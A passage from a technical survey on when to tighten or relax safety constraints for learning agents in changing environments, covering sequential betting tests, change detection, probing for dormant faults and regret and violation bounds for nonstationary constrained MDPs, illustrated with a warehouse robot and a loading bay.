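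A guess at the ratio of the loss from wrongly lifting a cap to the loss from wrongly keeping it can determine which detector looks better. *Cost Curves* (2006) discusses this problem for classifiers in general. Suppose one test wrongly lifts the cap in 1% of dangerous cases and wrongly keeps it in 40% of safe ones, while another has error rates of 3% and 10%. If dangerous and safe cases are equally likely, the second test has the lower expected loss when the ratio is below 15, and the first does above that.

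The managers may also change their minds about the losses after seeing the data, but an ordinary significance test requires them to fix the error rate in advance. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2022) shows that e-values, such as the wealth from a betting test, limit the expected loss from false rejections even if the managers set the losses afterwards. The limit applies to the losses they state, so it gives no protection if those losses are wrong.

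### "Still dangerous" as the null hypothesis

A statistical test limits the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, but not the probability of failing to reject a false one, which depends on the amount of data. Controlling false tightening therefore requires the null hypothesis "cost is within the limit", while controlling false relaxing requires "cost is still above the limit".

Using the wrong null can be dangerous when data are scarce. At a rate of 0.117, the robot has an 8% chance of completing 20 steps in the bay without a near miss. If the null is "within the limit", the test would not reject it after 20 such steps, and someone might take this as permission to lift the cap. Rejecting the null "above the limit" with a 1% error probability would take at least 90 safe steps in a row.

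The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces the same choice when it clears material that may be radioactive. The null hypothesis is that the material exceeds the release criterion in Scenario A, and that it meets the criterion in Scenario B. With too little data, the EPA is more likely to hold back clean material under Scenario A and to release contaminated material under Scenario B (EPA, 2015).

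Seldonian algorithms, described in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), have a similar default. They change a policy only if they have enough evidence that the new one meets their safety requirements. Otherwise they return "No Solution Found", and the operators can keep the existing policy. An algorithm that always returned this answer would satisfy the safety guarantee but be useless, so researchers also have to show that a method for relaxing constraints relaxes them when it should.

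### The reversed betting test

To test whether cost is low enough, the managers reverse the earlier bet against the limit $d$, so that wealth grows when costs are low:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \lambda_t(d-c_t)\big], \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t \le \frac{1}{1-d}.$$

If the expected cost of every step is at or above the limit, the probability that wealth ever reaches 100 is again at most 1%, by Ville's inequality.

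If the crew has left and the bay's rate is 0.003, the best bet takes about 116 steps in the bay to show that the rate is below 0.05. If the rate is 0.03, it takes about 940 steps in the bay, which amounts to 9,400 steps of the robot's work under the 10% cap. The managers could therefore wait a long time before they can relax the constraint, even in normal conditions.

Timans and colleagues give this reversed test only for independent observations whose distribution never changes. In that case, evidence that the cost was low is also evidence that it will stay low, so the set of settings shown to be safe never shrinks. In a changing environment, high wealth shows only that the cost was below the limit at some point. Suppose the managers' wealth is 90 when the crew returns and the rate jumps to 0.117. Three safe steps in a row would take their wealth past 100, and the chance of that is 69%,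 so the test would probably classify the bay as safe just after it had become dangerous.

Evidence of past danger is a reasonable ground for tightening a constraint, but relaxing one requires a claim about the future, and so an assumption about how conditions change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, assume that the environment varies smoothly. They forecast a policy's performance and adopt the policy only if the forecast passes a statistical test. An abrupt change, such as a crew arriving on a Monday morning, would violate their assumption.

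### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses a reversed bet in a changing environment. The method determines when a specialised language model, such as one that answers clinical questions in a hospital, may release an answer. An automatic verifier marks each answer as passing or failing, and the operator sets a limit on the proportion of failures among released answers.

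The model's uncertainty about each answer gives it a score, and the method releases answers whose score is below a threshold. A higher threshold is more permissive. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed list of candidate thresholds and start a separate bet for each, with "this threshold is unsafe" as the null hypothesis.
2. After each answer, update the bets for every threshold that would have allowed its release.
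3. Certify a threshold when its wealth is high enough, and use the most permissive certified threshold. If there is none, release nothing.
4. At times fixed in advance, cancel all certificates and start a new epoch with fresh bets.

With $m$ thresholds, the permitted probability of false certification for each one in epoch $j$ is

$$\delta_j = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 m j^2},$$

and certification requires a wealth of $1/\delta_j$. To prove that the method does not falsely certify, Khosravi and Huo follow each bet only until its threshold first becomes safe. Until then the null hypothesis is true at every step, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of certification to $\delta_j$. Summed over all thresholds and epochs, these probabilities come to $\delta$, because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the method therefore never certifies a threshold before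 it becomes safe.

The theorem also requires every certified threshold to stay safe until its epoch ends. Khosravi and Huo assume that the most permissive safe threshold never becomes stricter within an epoch. A less formal passage in their paper allows it to fall by one place in the list of thresholds, but the theorem does not. For the warehouse, the assumption would mean that danger can decrease but not increase during an epoch.

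This strong assumption seems to have failed in one of their own experiments. They retrained a mathematics model after each of eight rounds of 100 problems, and they estimate that the most permissive safe threshold fell three times. The method still stayed within its error limit in all 20 replays of that experiment. In a separate test with 160 rearranged data streams, it never exceeded the limit, but it released no answers in 9 of the 16 test conditions.

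Shorter epochs make the assumption more plausible but use up more time on certification. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart uses 100 to 400 rounds. As a rule of thumb, they suggest epochs of 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or 200 to 500 when the model changes quickly. Later epochs also require more evidence. With four candidate settings and $\delta = 0.01$, the required wealth is 658 in the first epoch and about 65,800 in the tenth. For a bay with a rate of 0.003, this would lengthen certification from about 163 steps to 279.

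The method also receives feedback even on answers it withholds, whereas a robot can't observe near misses on trips it doesn't make. A certificate lasts until the next restart, so the managers would need a separate detector to tighten the cap if the danger returned sooner.

### Many constraints and long deployments

A warehouse may have a separate constraint for each of 100 areas. If all 100 areas are dangerous and the managers test each one with a 1% probability of wrongly relaxing its constraint, they should expect one wrong relaxation on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one wrong relaxation is 63%. Timans and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own monitor, whose guarantee covers each setting over time but not the choice among several settings.

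The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. Each area must then reach a wealth of 10,000 instead of 100, and the time to confirm a rate of 0.003 doubles from 116 steps to 232. The correction remains valid even if the tests depend on one another.

A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this conflicts with the usual way of calibrating detectors, which gives them a finite average time to a false alarm. Such a detector will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes. If the managers act at that moment, all their alarms are false, however long the average time is.

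Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to limit the error divided by the expected monitoring time. Their main procedure runs an e-detector on each of $K$ streams and declares a change in the $r$ streams with the highest values, where $r$ is the largest number for which all $r$ values reach $K/(ar)$. Setting $a = q/H$ keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ whenever the managers choose to act within $H$ steps. With 20 areas, 10,000 steps and $q = 0.05$, declaring a change in one area alone requires a value of 4 million, but declaring changes in four areas together requires only 1 million in each. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) covers streams that operators add over time, as when the robot starts work in a new area.

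For relaxing constraints, a limit on the proportion of errors seems too lenient. If the managers correctly relax 19 constraints, a 5% false discovery rate allows one wrong relaxation that exposes people to danger. Limiting the expected number of wrong relaxations would be more natural. Dandapanthula and Ramdas do this with a fixed threshold for every stream. Their model lets each stream change only once, so neither procedure covers an area that becomes safe and then dangerous again.

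False alarms also accumulate over time. The managers can raise the threshold to limit the probability of a false alarm during a planned deployment. For a 1% limit over a million steps in the bay, an e-detector needs a threshold of 100 million, and confirming a rate of 0.003 then takes about 460 steps.

If there is no planned end date, they can use shrinking stakes instead. If the bay becomes safe at step 100,000, the stakes $1/\big(j(j+1)\big)$ give a delay of about 700 steps. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) suggests stakes that shrink more slowly, in proportion to $1/\big(j(1+\log j)^2\big)$. These would reduce the delay to about 550 steps.

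### Preventing oscillation

The loss calculation gives the same boundary for tightening and relaxing, a 1% probability of danger. Near that boundary, the cap could switch on and off repeatedly. If the probability of danger is 0.9%, one near miss raises it to 3.4%, and 14 safe steps bring it back below 1%. In a bay with a steady rate of 0.03 near misses per step, or about one every 33 steps, this cycle could repeat many times a day.

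Separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing reduce the switching. *Two switching multiple disorder problems for Brownian motions* (Gapeev, 2010) proves that two thresholds with a gap between them are optimal in a model where a hidden state switches back and forth and every false alarm carries a penalty. If false alarms had no penalty of their own, the best rule would be to follow the more probable state. The proof assumes continuous observations with normally distributed noise, known rates and equal losses per unit of time in either wrong setting. None of these assumptions fits the warehouse well, so tightening at a 1% probability of danger and relaxing at 0.1%, for example, would be an engineering judgement. However, the gap keeps the cap in place longer after the danger has passed.

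A minimum wait between relaxations directly limits switching. If the managers allow at most one relaxation every 10,000 steps, a deployment of a million steps can have no more than about 100 relaxations. If each has at most a 0.01% probability of being false, the probability of any false relaxation is at most their sum, about 1%. The length of the wait is a judgement, and a bay that becomes safe early in the wait stays restricted until the end. There should be no such wait before tightening.

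Partial relaxation limits the harm from a mistake, but it also slows detection. Suppose the managers raise the cap from 10% to 15% instead of 40%, and the bay's rate is really 0.117. The number of extra near misses per 1,000 steps falls from 34.8 to 5.8. But the robot spends less time in the bay, so the 121 steps there that CUSUM needs take about 800 steps in all instead of 300. By the time of the alarm, the robot has had 4.7 extra near misses instead of 10.5, so partial relaxation cuts the harm by a little more than half. The managers can then restore the old cap, but that doesn't undo any injury that has already happened. If the bay is safe, the company gives up most of the extra deliveries while the cap stays at 15%.

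Human approval is more useful if the supervisor knows something that isn't in the data, such as that the crew is due back on Monday. She adds little if she only looks at the same near-miss counts. Even if she caught half of all wrong relaxations, the managers could get the same improvement by doubling the required wealth, which takes about 17 more steps in the bay. Her approval also takes time and may become a formality if nearly every request is sound. It seems best to require approval for relaxing a constraint and to let the system tighten one at once, with a review afterwards.

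## Changes the agent cannot observe because it obeys the constraint

The more strictly a constraint keeps the agent away from a hazard, the less evidence the agent collects for relaxing the constraint. If the loading bay's risk falls from 0.117 near misses per step to 0.03, a CUSUM test needs about 183 steps in the bay to detect the change. Under the 10% cap, the robot must work for about 1,830 steps to spend that many in the bay. If the managers respond to the danger by cutting the robot's time there to 0.1%, detection takes about 183,000 steps. If they close the bay, the test never detects the change.

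Closing the bay hides a rise in risk in the same way. If a second crew moves in, the robot endangers nobody while the bay is closed, but the managers' estimate of the risk is too low. They may rely on that estimate the next time a blocked aisle forces the robot through the bay.

### Dormant changes

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define this situation for robots with a weakened motor that the current task doesn't use. They call a change dormant under the current policy $\pi_0$ if, in simplified notation,

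$$\mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{old},\,T} = \mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\text{new},\,T} \quad \text{for every } T \text{ from } \tau \text{ to } R-1 .$$

Here $\mathbb{P}^{\pi_0}_{\cdot,\,T}$ is the probability distribution of the states and actions up to step $T$, $\tau$ is the time of the change, and $R$ is the time when the agent learns its next task. A motor that has dropped to 35% of its strength multiplies every command by 0.35. If the policy only sends that motor commands of zero, the robot moves exactly as before.

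They also give a condition that guarantees dormancy, which is that the policy never reaches any state-action pair where the change alters the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$. The probability of a trajectory is the product of $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s,a)$ over its steps, so under this condition it stays the same. Any detector that only watches the current policy therefore raises an alarm with the same probability whether or not the change has happened. More data can't help, though it would if the robot visited the bay even occasionally.

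Nguyen and Huynh study only changes in dynamics, so applying their definition to safety costs requires a short inference. If the record includes costs, each step contributes one more factor to the product, the probability of the observed cost given the state and action. If that probability changes only in the bay and the robot never goes there, the product is again the same, so the crew's departure is dormant.

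A change is dormant only if it affects none of the recorded data. If the crew has moved from the bay to the open floor and raised the risk on the floor from 0.001 to 0.004, a CUSUM test there would detect the rise in about 3,600 steps. This would be a good reason to check the bay, though it wouldn't show that the bay is now safe.

### Probing for a hidden fault

To find dormant faults, Nguyen and Huynh interrupt the robot's work with short test movements. Their method, EG-MPT, has five steps:

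1. Before deployment, predict how the robot responds to a brief pulse on each motor, both in working order and with a known fault.
2. During operation, choose the pulse that should most reduce the expected loss from misjudging the fault, per unit of testing cost.
3. Compare the response with the two predictions, sort the result into one of five grades, and update the probability that each motor is faulty.
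4. Raise an alarm when the evidence is strong enough. If the grade favours a fault, also use the size of the response to estimate how much strength the motor has left.
5. Prepare a corrected policy for each possible next task. Use it if a lower bound on its reward is high enough, and otherwise use a fallback policy.

The tests used six simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In 80% of trials, one unused motor dropped to 35% of its strength. The robot could send one pulse every five rounds, which allowed roughly three to seven pulses between the fault and the next task. The alarm threshold was set to limit false alarms to 5% of fault-free trials. The table shows the percentage of faults each approach detected.

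| Simulated body | Unused motors | Random pulses | Best of the other methods | EG-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Hopper | 2 | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |
| Ant | 7 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| Humanoid | 16 | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |

Detection is poor when there are many motors to check, since seven pulses can't cover sixteen motors. In a separate test on the four harder bodies, increasing the number of pulses after the fault from two to six raised EG-MPT's detection rate from 20% to 69%. Finding nothing after a few probes is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. The lower bounds on reward were also less reliable than intended, with a violation rate of 15.4% against a target of 10% in another test on four bodies. That gap would be worrying if managers used such a bound to lift a safety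 constraint.

Probing the bay is harder than probing a motor. A motor's response to a pulse is detailed and follows a known pattern, so a handful of pulses can be enough. A safe step in the bay supplies only 0.094 units of evidence. The simulator also starts each pulse from a saved state, which isn't possible in a warehouse. The experiments assign a small fixed penalty to each step of a probe, but a step in the bay may endanger someone.

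### Choosing where to look

In bandit quickest detection, an agent chooses one of several sources of data at each step and sees only that one. It must detect a change that may affect only some of them. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, prove that when false alarms are rare, the delay is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\max_a D_a},$$

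where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of a false alarm before a fixed time, and $D_a$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observations that action $a$ produces after the change and before it. The fastest way to detect a change is to keep taking the most informative action. For a fall in risk confined to the bay, a step on the open floor has a divergence of zero and a step in the bay has one of 0.050, so the best place to wait for the bay to become safe is in the bay. If the constraint rules that out, the largest available divergence is zero and the bound is infinite.

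Since the agent doesn't know in advance which action is most informative, Gopalan and colleagues use forced exploration. With probability $\varepsilon$ their agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the most informative action for its current best guess about the change. With two areas and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robot would spend at least 5% of its steps in the bay. While the risk there is 0.117, spending 5% of its steps in the bay would cause 5.9 near misses per 1,000 total steps, compared with 3.9 for all its work in normal conditions.

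In *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023) criticise this analysis. Limiting false alarms only before a fixed time permits a rule that raises an alarm as soon as that time has passed. The proven upper bound on the delay is also more than 160 times the lower bound. They instead require a minimum average time $\gamma$ to a false alarm, and show that the best possible worst-case delay is about $\log\gamma / \max_a D_a$. Their procedure achieves this delay by estimating the change from a window of recent data and exploring at random on a share of steps that shrinks to zero.

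The procedure of Veeravalli and colleagues requires every possible change to be visible under at least one available action. A dormant change meets this requirement only if some permitted action would expose it. Closing the bay removes that action, so the agent cannot detect the change however it chooses among the remaining actions.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Where to Look*, treat the evidence from each observation as a reward and use the UCB rule from bandit problems to choose which source to observe. Before a change, the average evidence is negative for every source, and least negative for the one whose data would change least. The rule would settle on this least useful source, so they restart it at regular intervals. The detection delay is asymptotically the best possible. In simulations with ten sources, of which one changed strongly and two slightly, the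 method detected changes sooner than Veeravalli and colleagues' procedure at the same false-alarm rate. A version that doesn't need to know the distributions, built on the GLR test, did better than visiting the sources in rotation, but it has no proof yet.

"Best possible" here refers only to delay. With Huang and colleagues' settings and an average of 10,000 steps to a false alarm, the rule restarts every 18 steps and tries every source at least once each time. A robot that followed it would have at least 6.5 near misses per 1,000 steps in the dangerous bay to find out whether the danger had passed.

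### Observing on a budget

*Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) limits how often the agent may use each source of observations before the change. If $S^i_k$ is 1 when the agent uses source $i$ at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, the long-run average of $S^i_k$ must stay below a chosen $\beta_i$ while nothing has changed. In the paper's example, a battery-powered intruder alarm has a low-power motion sensor and a video camera that is more accurate but uses more power. The alarm starts with the camera and keeps a CUSUM score. When the score falls below zero, the alarm switches to the motion sensor until the score recovers or a set number of readings has passed. The detection delay is within a constant of the delay with the camera always on.

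They also let the agent observe nothing for a while, so the robot could visit the bay in bursts. The managers run the CUSUM test for a fall from 0.117 to 0.03, and the robot stays in the bay while the score is at least zero. When the score drops below zero, the robot keeps away for 11,300 steps, and then the score restarts from zero. While the bay is dangerous, a burst lasts about 11 steps on average, so the robot still spends only 0.1% of its time there. Once the risk has fallen to 0.03, a little over half of all bursts continue until the alarm. The alarm then comes after about 15,000 steps on average, compared with 183,000 when the visits are spread evenly. The false-alarm guarantee per visit is unchanged, because the pauses don't affect the score.

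A burst of two hundred consecutive steps in the bay may fall entirely within the crew's lunch break, which would look like the crew's departure. The managers could require evidence from several shifts, but they would then take longer to detect a real departure.

Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, build the choice of observations into the agent's policy. They point out that the policy that earns the most reward may provide very little information about a change. Their agent uses two thresholds, $B < A$, on its detection score:

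- at or below $B$, it follows the best policy for the old conditions;
- between $B$ and $A$, it takes the most informative action in each state;
- above $A$, it switches to the best policy for the new conditions.

The two-threshold rule was tested on a simulated warehouse that orders stock, in which the pattern of customer demand changes. "Cost" here is what the agent minimises, not a safety signal. In one setting, the total cost was 4,057 for an agent told in advance when the change would come, 4,579 for the two-threshold agent, and 4,980 for an agent that never probed. Across six settings, the two-threshold rule closed between 29% and 43% of the gap between the agent that never probed and the one told in advance.

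An agent that probes only when it suspects a change avoids unnecessary probes, but a dormant change gives it no evidence to suspect one. A CUSUM score would stay at zero, so the agent would never probe. The scores that Banerjee and colleagues use in their experiments also rise as time passes without evidence, so the score would eventually cross $B$ and the agent would probe. A rule of this kind seems necessary for a closed bay.

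### When the probe can cause the harm

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the basic obstacle as learning which actions are catastrophic without trying them. A probe that relies only on near misses cannot avoid this obstacle. Suppose the managers will lift the cap after a series of visits with no near miss, and want at most a 1% chance of doing so wrongly when the bay's risk is at their limit of 0.05. At that risk, the series must have at least a 99% chance of including a near miss, so the test can detect a dangerous bay only if near misses happen there.

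The managers can still limit the damage by letting the robot leave at the first near miss, so that the probe causes at most one. The robot needs 90 safe steps in a row to meet the 1% requirement. If the risk is still 0.117, a near miss will almost certainly happen first, after 8.5 steps on average. If the crew has gone and the risk is 0.003, the robot completes the 90 steps 76% of the time. If the risk is 0.03, which is also within the limit, it completes them only 6% of the time. The probe can therefore detect a nearly empty bay but not a normally busy one. Repeating it until it succeeds would raise the chance of wrongly lifting the cap.

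One near miss may be acceptable if it allows the bay to be reopened, but one collision is not, so a probe that provides evidence only through collisions is also unacceptable. For serious harms, the robot needs a measurement that gives warning before the harm occurs, such as its distance to the nearest person.

Whether the robot can probe the bay also depends on the form of the constraint. If the managers' limit is an average of 0.005 near misses per step, the robot could spend 3.4% of its steps in a bay with a risk of 0.117 and still comply, so a probing budget of 0.1% is well within the limit. Over a million steps, that budget would still produce about 117 near misses if the bay stayed dangerous. A limit of 0.05 on every step would forbid even one visit. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy used during learning to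 be safe, not only the final one. Under that requirement, the managers would need evidence that the bay is safe before sending the robot there to check.

Some methods escape this circle by reasoning from neighbouring places. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, start from a set of decisions known to be safe and estimate a lower bound $l(x)$ on the safety of each decision $x$. With a single safety measure, they add a new decision $x'$ if some $x$ already in the set satisfies

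$$l(x) - L_x\, d(x,x') - L_t \ge 0,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the decisions, $L_x$ is the most that safety can change per unit of distance, and $L_t$ is the most that it can change in one time step. Suppose the robot at the bay door has at least 1.2 metres more clearance than it needs. If clearance can fall by 0.5 metres for each metre it advances and by 0.2 metres per time step, it can safely go 2 metres further in. There it measures again.

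This method needs no change detector, and the safe set can shrink as well as grow. If the set becomes empty, the algorithm stops. But the guarantee depends on knowing how fast safety can change. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) uses a similar method for a simulated lunar rover. It explicitly excludes all-or-nothing hazards such as cliffs, as well as hazards that appear suddenly between one step and the next, so it does not cover a worker who steps out from behind a lorry.

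The robot could also probe more gently by driving through the bay at a quarter of its usual speed. Because this is a different action, a week without near misses would be evidence for allowing slow driving in the bay, but only indirect evidence about driving at normal speed.

### Evidence that needs no visits

A camera at the bay door can count people without endangering them. It measures the cause of the risk rather than the risk itself, so the managers must assume that the two are still related in the same way. This assumption is safe if the camera shows an empty bay, since near misses require people. It is weaker if the crew has halved, because the remaining workers may move around more. The camera could also serve as the cheap source in Lubenia and Banerjee's scheme, with visits made only when it suggests a change. Their proof requires that the cheap source can detect the change on its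 own.

A simulator can't reveal whether the crew has left, because it contains only what its designers put in. It can help convert a measurement into a risk, for example by estimating how often the robot would come too close to someone if there were three people in the bay instead of six. A forecast has a similar limitation. Tomashevskiy proposes generating constraints from a prediction of the coming context, and a staff roster might well predict the risk in the bay. But the robot learned how the roster relates to the risk while it was still entering the bay, and it can't notice a change in that relationship while the bay is closed.

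Other vehicles, such as human-driven forklifts, may still be using the bay. Using their records adds no danger, since the forklifts would be there anyway. Their near-miss rate may differ from the robot's because people behave differently around a driver they can see, so a fall in the forklifts' rate is more informative than its level. Sharing the probes among ten identical robots gives an answer ten times sooner, because each robot needs only about 18 of the 183 visits, but it doesn't reduce the expected total number of near misses.

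The quickest way to find out is often to have someone look. If the crew has moved out, a supervisor can see this in a minute, while the robot would need thousands of steps. She can also ask whether the crew is coming back, which the robot can't learn from its visits. But she can't tell a risk of 0.03 from one of 0.06 by looking, and she may arrive during a break. It therefore seems best to start with the supervisor and the camera, and to send the robot in only if they suggest that the bay has become safer. The robot would then make most of its visits when the risk was already low, instead of visiting at a fixed rate throughout the dangerous period.

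## Guarantees for algorithms that adapt without detecting a change

Some algorithms adapt to change without first detecting it. They discard old data on a schedule, whether or not anything has changed. They also assume that conditions change by a limited amount over the whole run, which lets theorists prove bounds on how much reward the agent loses and how far it exceeds its cost limit.

### Variation budgets

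A variation budget is an upper limit on the total change during a run. For the cost function, over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the total change is

$$B_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{s,a} \big|c_{k+1,h}(s,a) - c_{k,h}(s,a)\big| .$$

The totals for rewards and transitions are defined similarly, and $B$ is the sum of all three totals. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition.

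Suppose an episode is a warehouse trip of 100 steps. A rise in the bay's risk from 0.03 to 0.117 adds 0.087 to the budget for each step, or 8.7 in all. A sudden rise and a slow drift to the same level use the same budget, while a rise followed by an equal fall uses twice as much. Because the formula takes the largest change anywhere, it also counts dormant changes in a closed bay.

The budget determines how quickly to forget. Suppose the agent estimates costs from the last $W$ episodes only. Random error contributes about $1/\sqrt{W}$ per episode, and outdated data contribute at most the change within the window. Over the whole run, and leaving out constants, the errors add up to

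$$\frac{K}{\sqrt{W}} + BW .$$

A window of about $(K/B)^{2/3}$ balances the two terms and gives a total of about $K^{2/3}B^{1/3}$. For fixed $B$, this total is sublinear in $K$, meaning that the average error per episode shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows.

### Periodic restarts

The first algorithm of this kind for nonstationary CMDPs came from Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*. Rewards, costs and transitions may all change, and the agent knows the variation budgets in advance. The algorithm works as follows:

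1. Every $L$ episodes, reset the policy so that it chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Run the policy for an episode and record the rewards and costs of the states and actions it visits.
3. Raise the fine for unsafe behaviour if the policy's estimated cost is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Estimate the future reward and cost of each action, using only data since the last data restart. These restarts come every $W$ episodes. Where data are scarce, assume the best, so that the agent explores.
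5. Shift the policy towards actions that do well after the fine.

The proofs rely on one of two conditions on the constraint. The first is that the agent knows how much the costs and transitions can change between consecutive restarts, and some policy meets the limit in every episode. This condition suits an operator with a forecast, for example of energy demand. The second is that some policy stays below the limit by at least a known margin $\gamma$ in every episode.

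With a finite number of states and the margin condition, the regret and the constraint violation are both at most

$$\gamma^{-1}\, |S|^{2/3} |A|^{1/3} H^{5/2} K^{2/3} (B + B_*)^{1/3},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The regret here is dynamic, which means that it compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode's conditions. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $B_*$ measures how much the best policy changes. With the forecast condition, the designer can trade one guarantee against the other. Both totals can grow as $K^{3/4}$, or the regret can grow as $K^{2/3}$ and the violation as $K^{5/6}$.

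Suppose the warehouse limit is 0.006 near misses per step, or 0.6 per trip. A robot that stays on the open floor has 0.1 near misses per trip, so the margin $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the crew moved onto the floor and raised the risk there to 0.004 per step, or 0.4 per trip, the margin would fall to 0.2 and the bound would be 2.5 times larger.

The bound is too large to be informative for any warehouse of realistic size. With two areas, two actions, a margin of 0.5 and hidden factors equal to 1, it is about $400{,}000\, K^{2/3} B^{1/3}$. The excess cannot exceed 100 near misses per trip, because a trip has only 100 steps. For a budget of 8.7, the bound falls below this trivial limit only after more than 500 billion trips. The theorem is useful for showing how violations grow with the length of the run and the amount of change, but not for predicting their number.

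### What "zero violation" means

Wei and colleagues' algorithm is model-free, which means that it learns the value of each action without estimating transition probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Divide the run into frames of $K^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes.
2. At the start of each frame, reset the estimates of future reward and future safety to their highest possible values.
3. Choose the action with the highest weighted sum of the two estimates. Update the estimates after each step, with bonuses for scarce data and for change within the frame.
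4. At the end of the frame, increase the weight on safety if the average estimate fell short of the requirement plus a small extra margin $\varepsilon$. Otherwise reduce it.

The regret grows as $H^4 |S|^{1/2} |A|^{1/2} B^{1/3} K^{4/5}$, and the theorem states that the constraint violation is zero. The violation in question, written for a cost limit $d$ per episode, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d)\Big],$$

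where $J_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$. Safe episodes therefore cancel unsafe ones. Suppose a blocked aisle raises the expected number of near misses to 1.26 per trip for 1,000 trips, and the robot then makes 9,000 trips at 0.39. The early trips exceed the limit of 0.6 by a total of 660 near misses, but the later ones fall short of it by 1,890. This run would count as having zero violation.

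The proof relies on this cancellation. The agent aims $\varepsilon$ below the limit in each episode, and the accumulated difference eventually outweighs its earlier errors. The theorem also requires a very long run. For the warehouse, with a margin of 0.5 near misses per trip, its condition on $K$ is met only after more than $10^{39}$ trips, even before a further logarithmic factor. In a simulated grid, Wei and colleagues found that their method met the constraint, while a baseline that ignored constraints and one that assumed a stationary environment did not.

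Ding and Lavaei also let episodes below the limit offset violations. They justify using a long-run total with the example of energy systems, where a surplus at one time can balance a shortage at another. That is reasonable for energy, but a trip without an injury doesn't make up for an earlier trip with one. Positive violation is a stricter measure that replaces each $J_k - d$ with $\max(0, J_k - d)$, which gives 660 in the example.

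*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) lists three current meanings of "hard constraint": positive violation that grows sublinearly, positive violation that stays below a constant, and no violation in any episode. Only the last would satisfy managers who want every trip to be within the limit.

### Allowing for change without restarts

An agent can also keep all its data and widen its margins of error. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* and bound positive violation. Their theory allows rewards and costs to change arbitrarily between episodes but requires fixed transitions, so it does not cover a blocked aisle.

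They measure change by a "corruption" $C$. For costs, it is the total distance between the average costs in each of the $T$ episodes and the single fixed cost table that fits the whole run best. Rewards have their own total, and $C$ is the larger of the two. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Average all past rewards and costs for each state and action.
2. Compute a margin of error from the usual statistical term plus $C/N + C/T$, where $N$ is the number of visits to that state and action.
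3. Add the margin to the reward and subtract it from the cost.
4. Choose the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the limit.

With high probability, regret and positive violation both grow at most as $\sqrt{T} + C$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. Regret compares the algorithm with the best single policy that meets the limit on average over the run, which may still exceed the limit in some episodes.

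Unlike a variation budget, corruption grows with how long a change lasts. If the bay's risk rises to 0.117 for 50 trips and then returns to 0.03, each affected entry in the cost table adds 4.35 to the corruption. If the risk rises halfway through 10,000 trips and stays there, each entry adds 435, and that amount doubles if the run is twice as long and the rise still comes halfway through. The guarantee is therefore much better suited to a temporary disturbance than to a lasting change such as a new crew.

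Subtracting the margin from the cost makes the agent assume that each place is as safe as the data plausibly allow. Overestimating $C$ therefore weakens the bound on violation, while underestimating it leaves the bound intact but may exclude the best policy. A low guess is better when safety is the main concern. If $C$ is unknown, a master algorithm runs copies with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which to follow. With 10,000 episodes it needs 14 copies. The bound has the same form, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

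The dependence on $C$ reflects a 2009 impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues. When constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against a policy that meets the constraints on average. Later work either gets closer to this limit or uses a different benchmark.

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose regret and positive violation grow as $\sqrt{K}$ when costs change arbitrarily. The paper compares the agent only with policies that satisfy the constraint in every episode. It also assumes that the agent sees the entire cost function after each episode, including the costs of places it did not visit. In the warehouse, the agent would need to know the risk in a closed bay.

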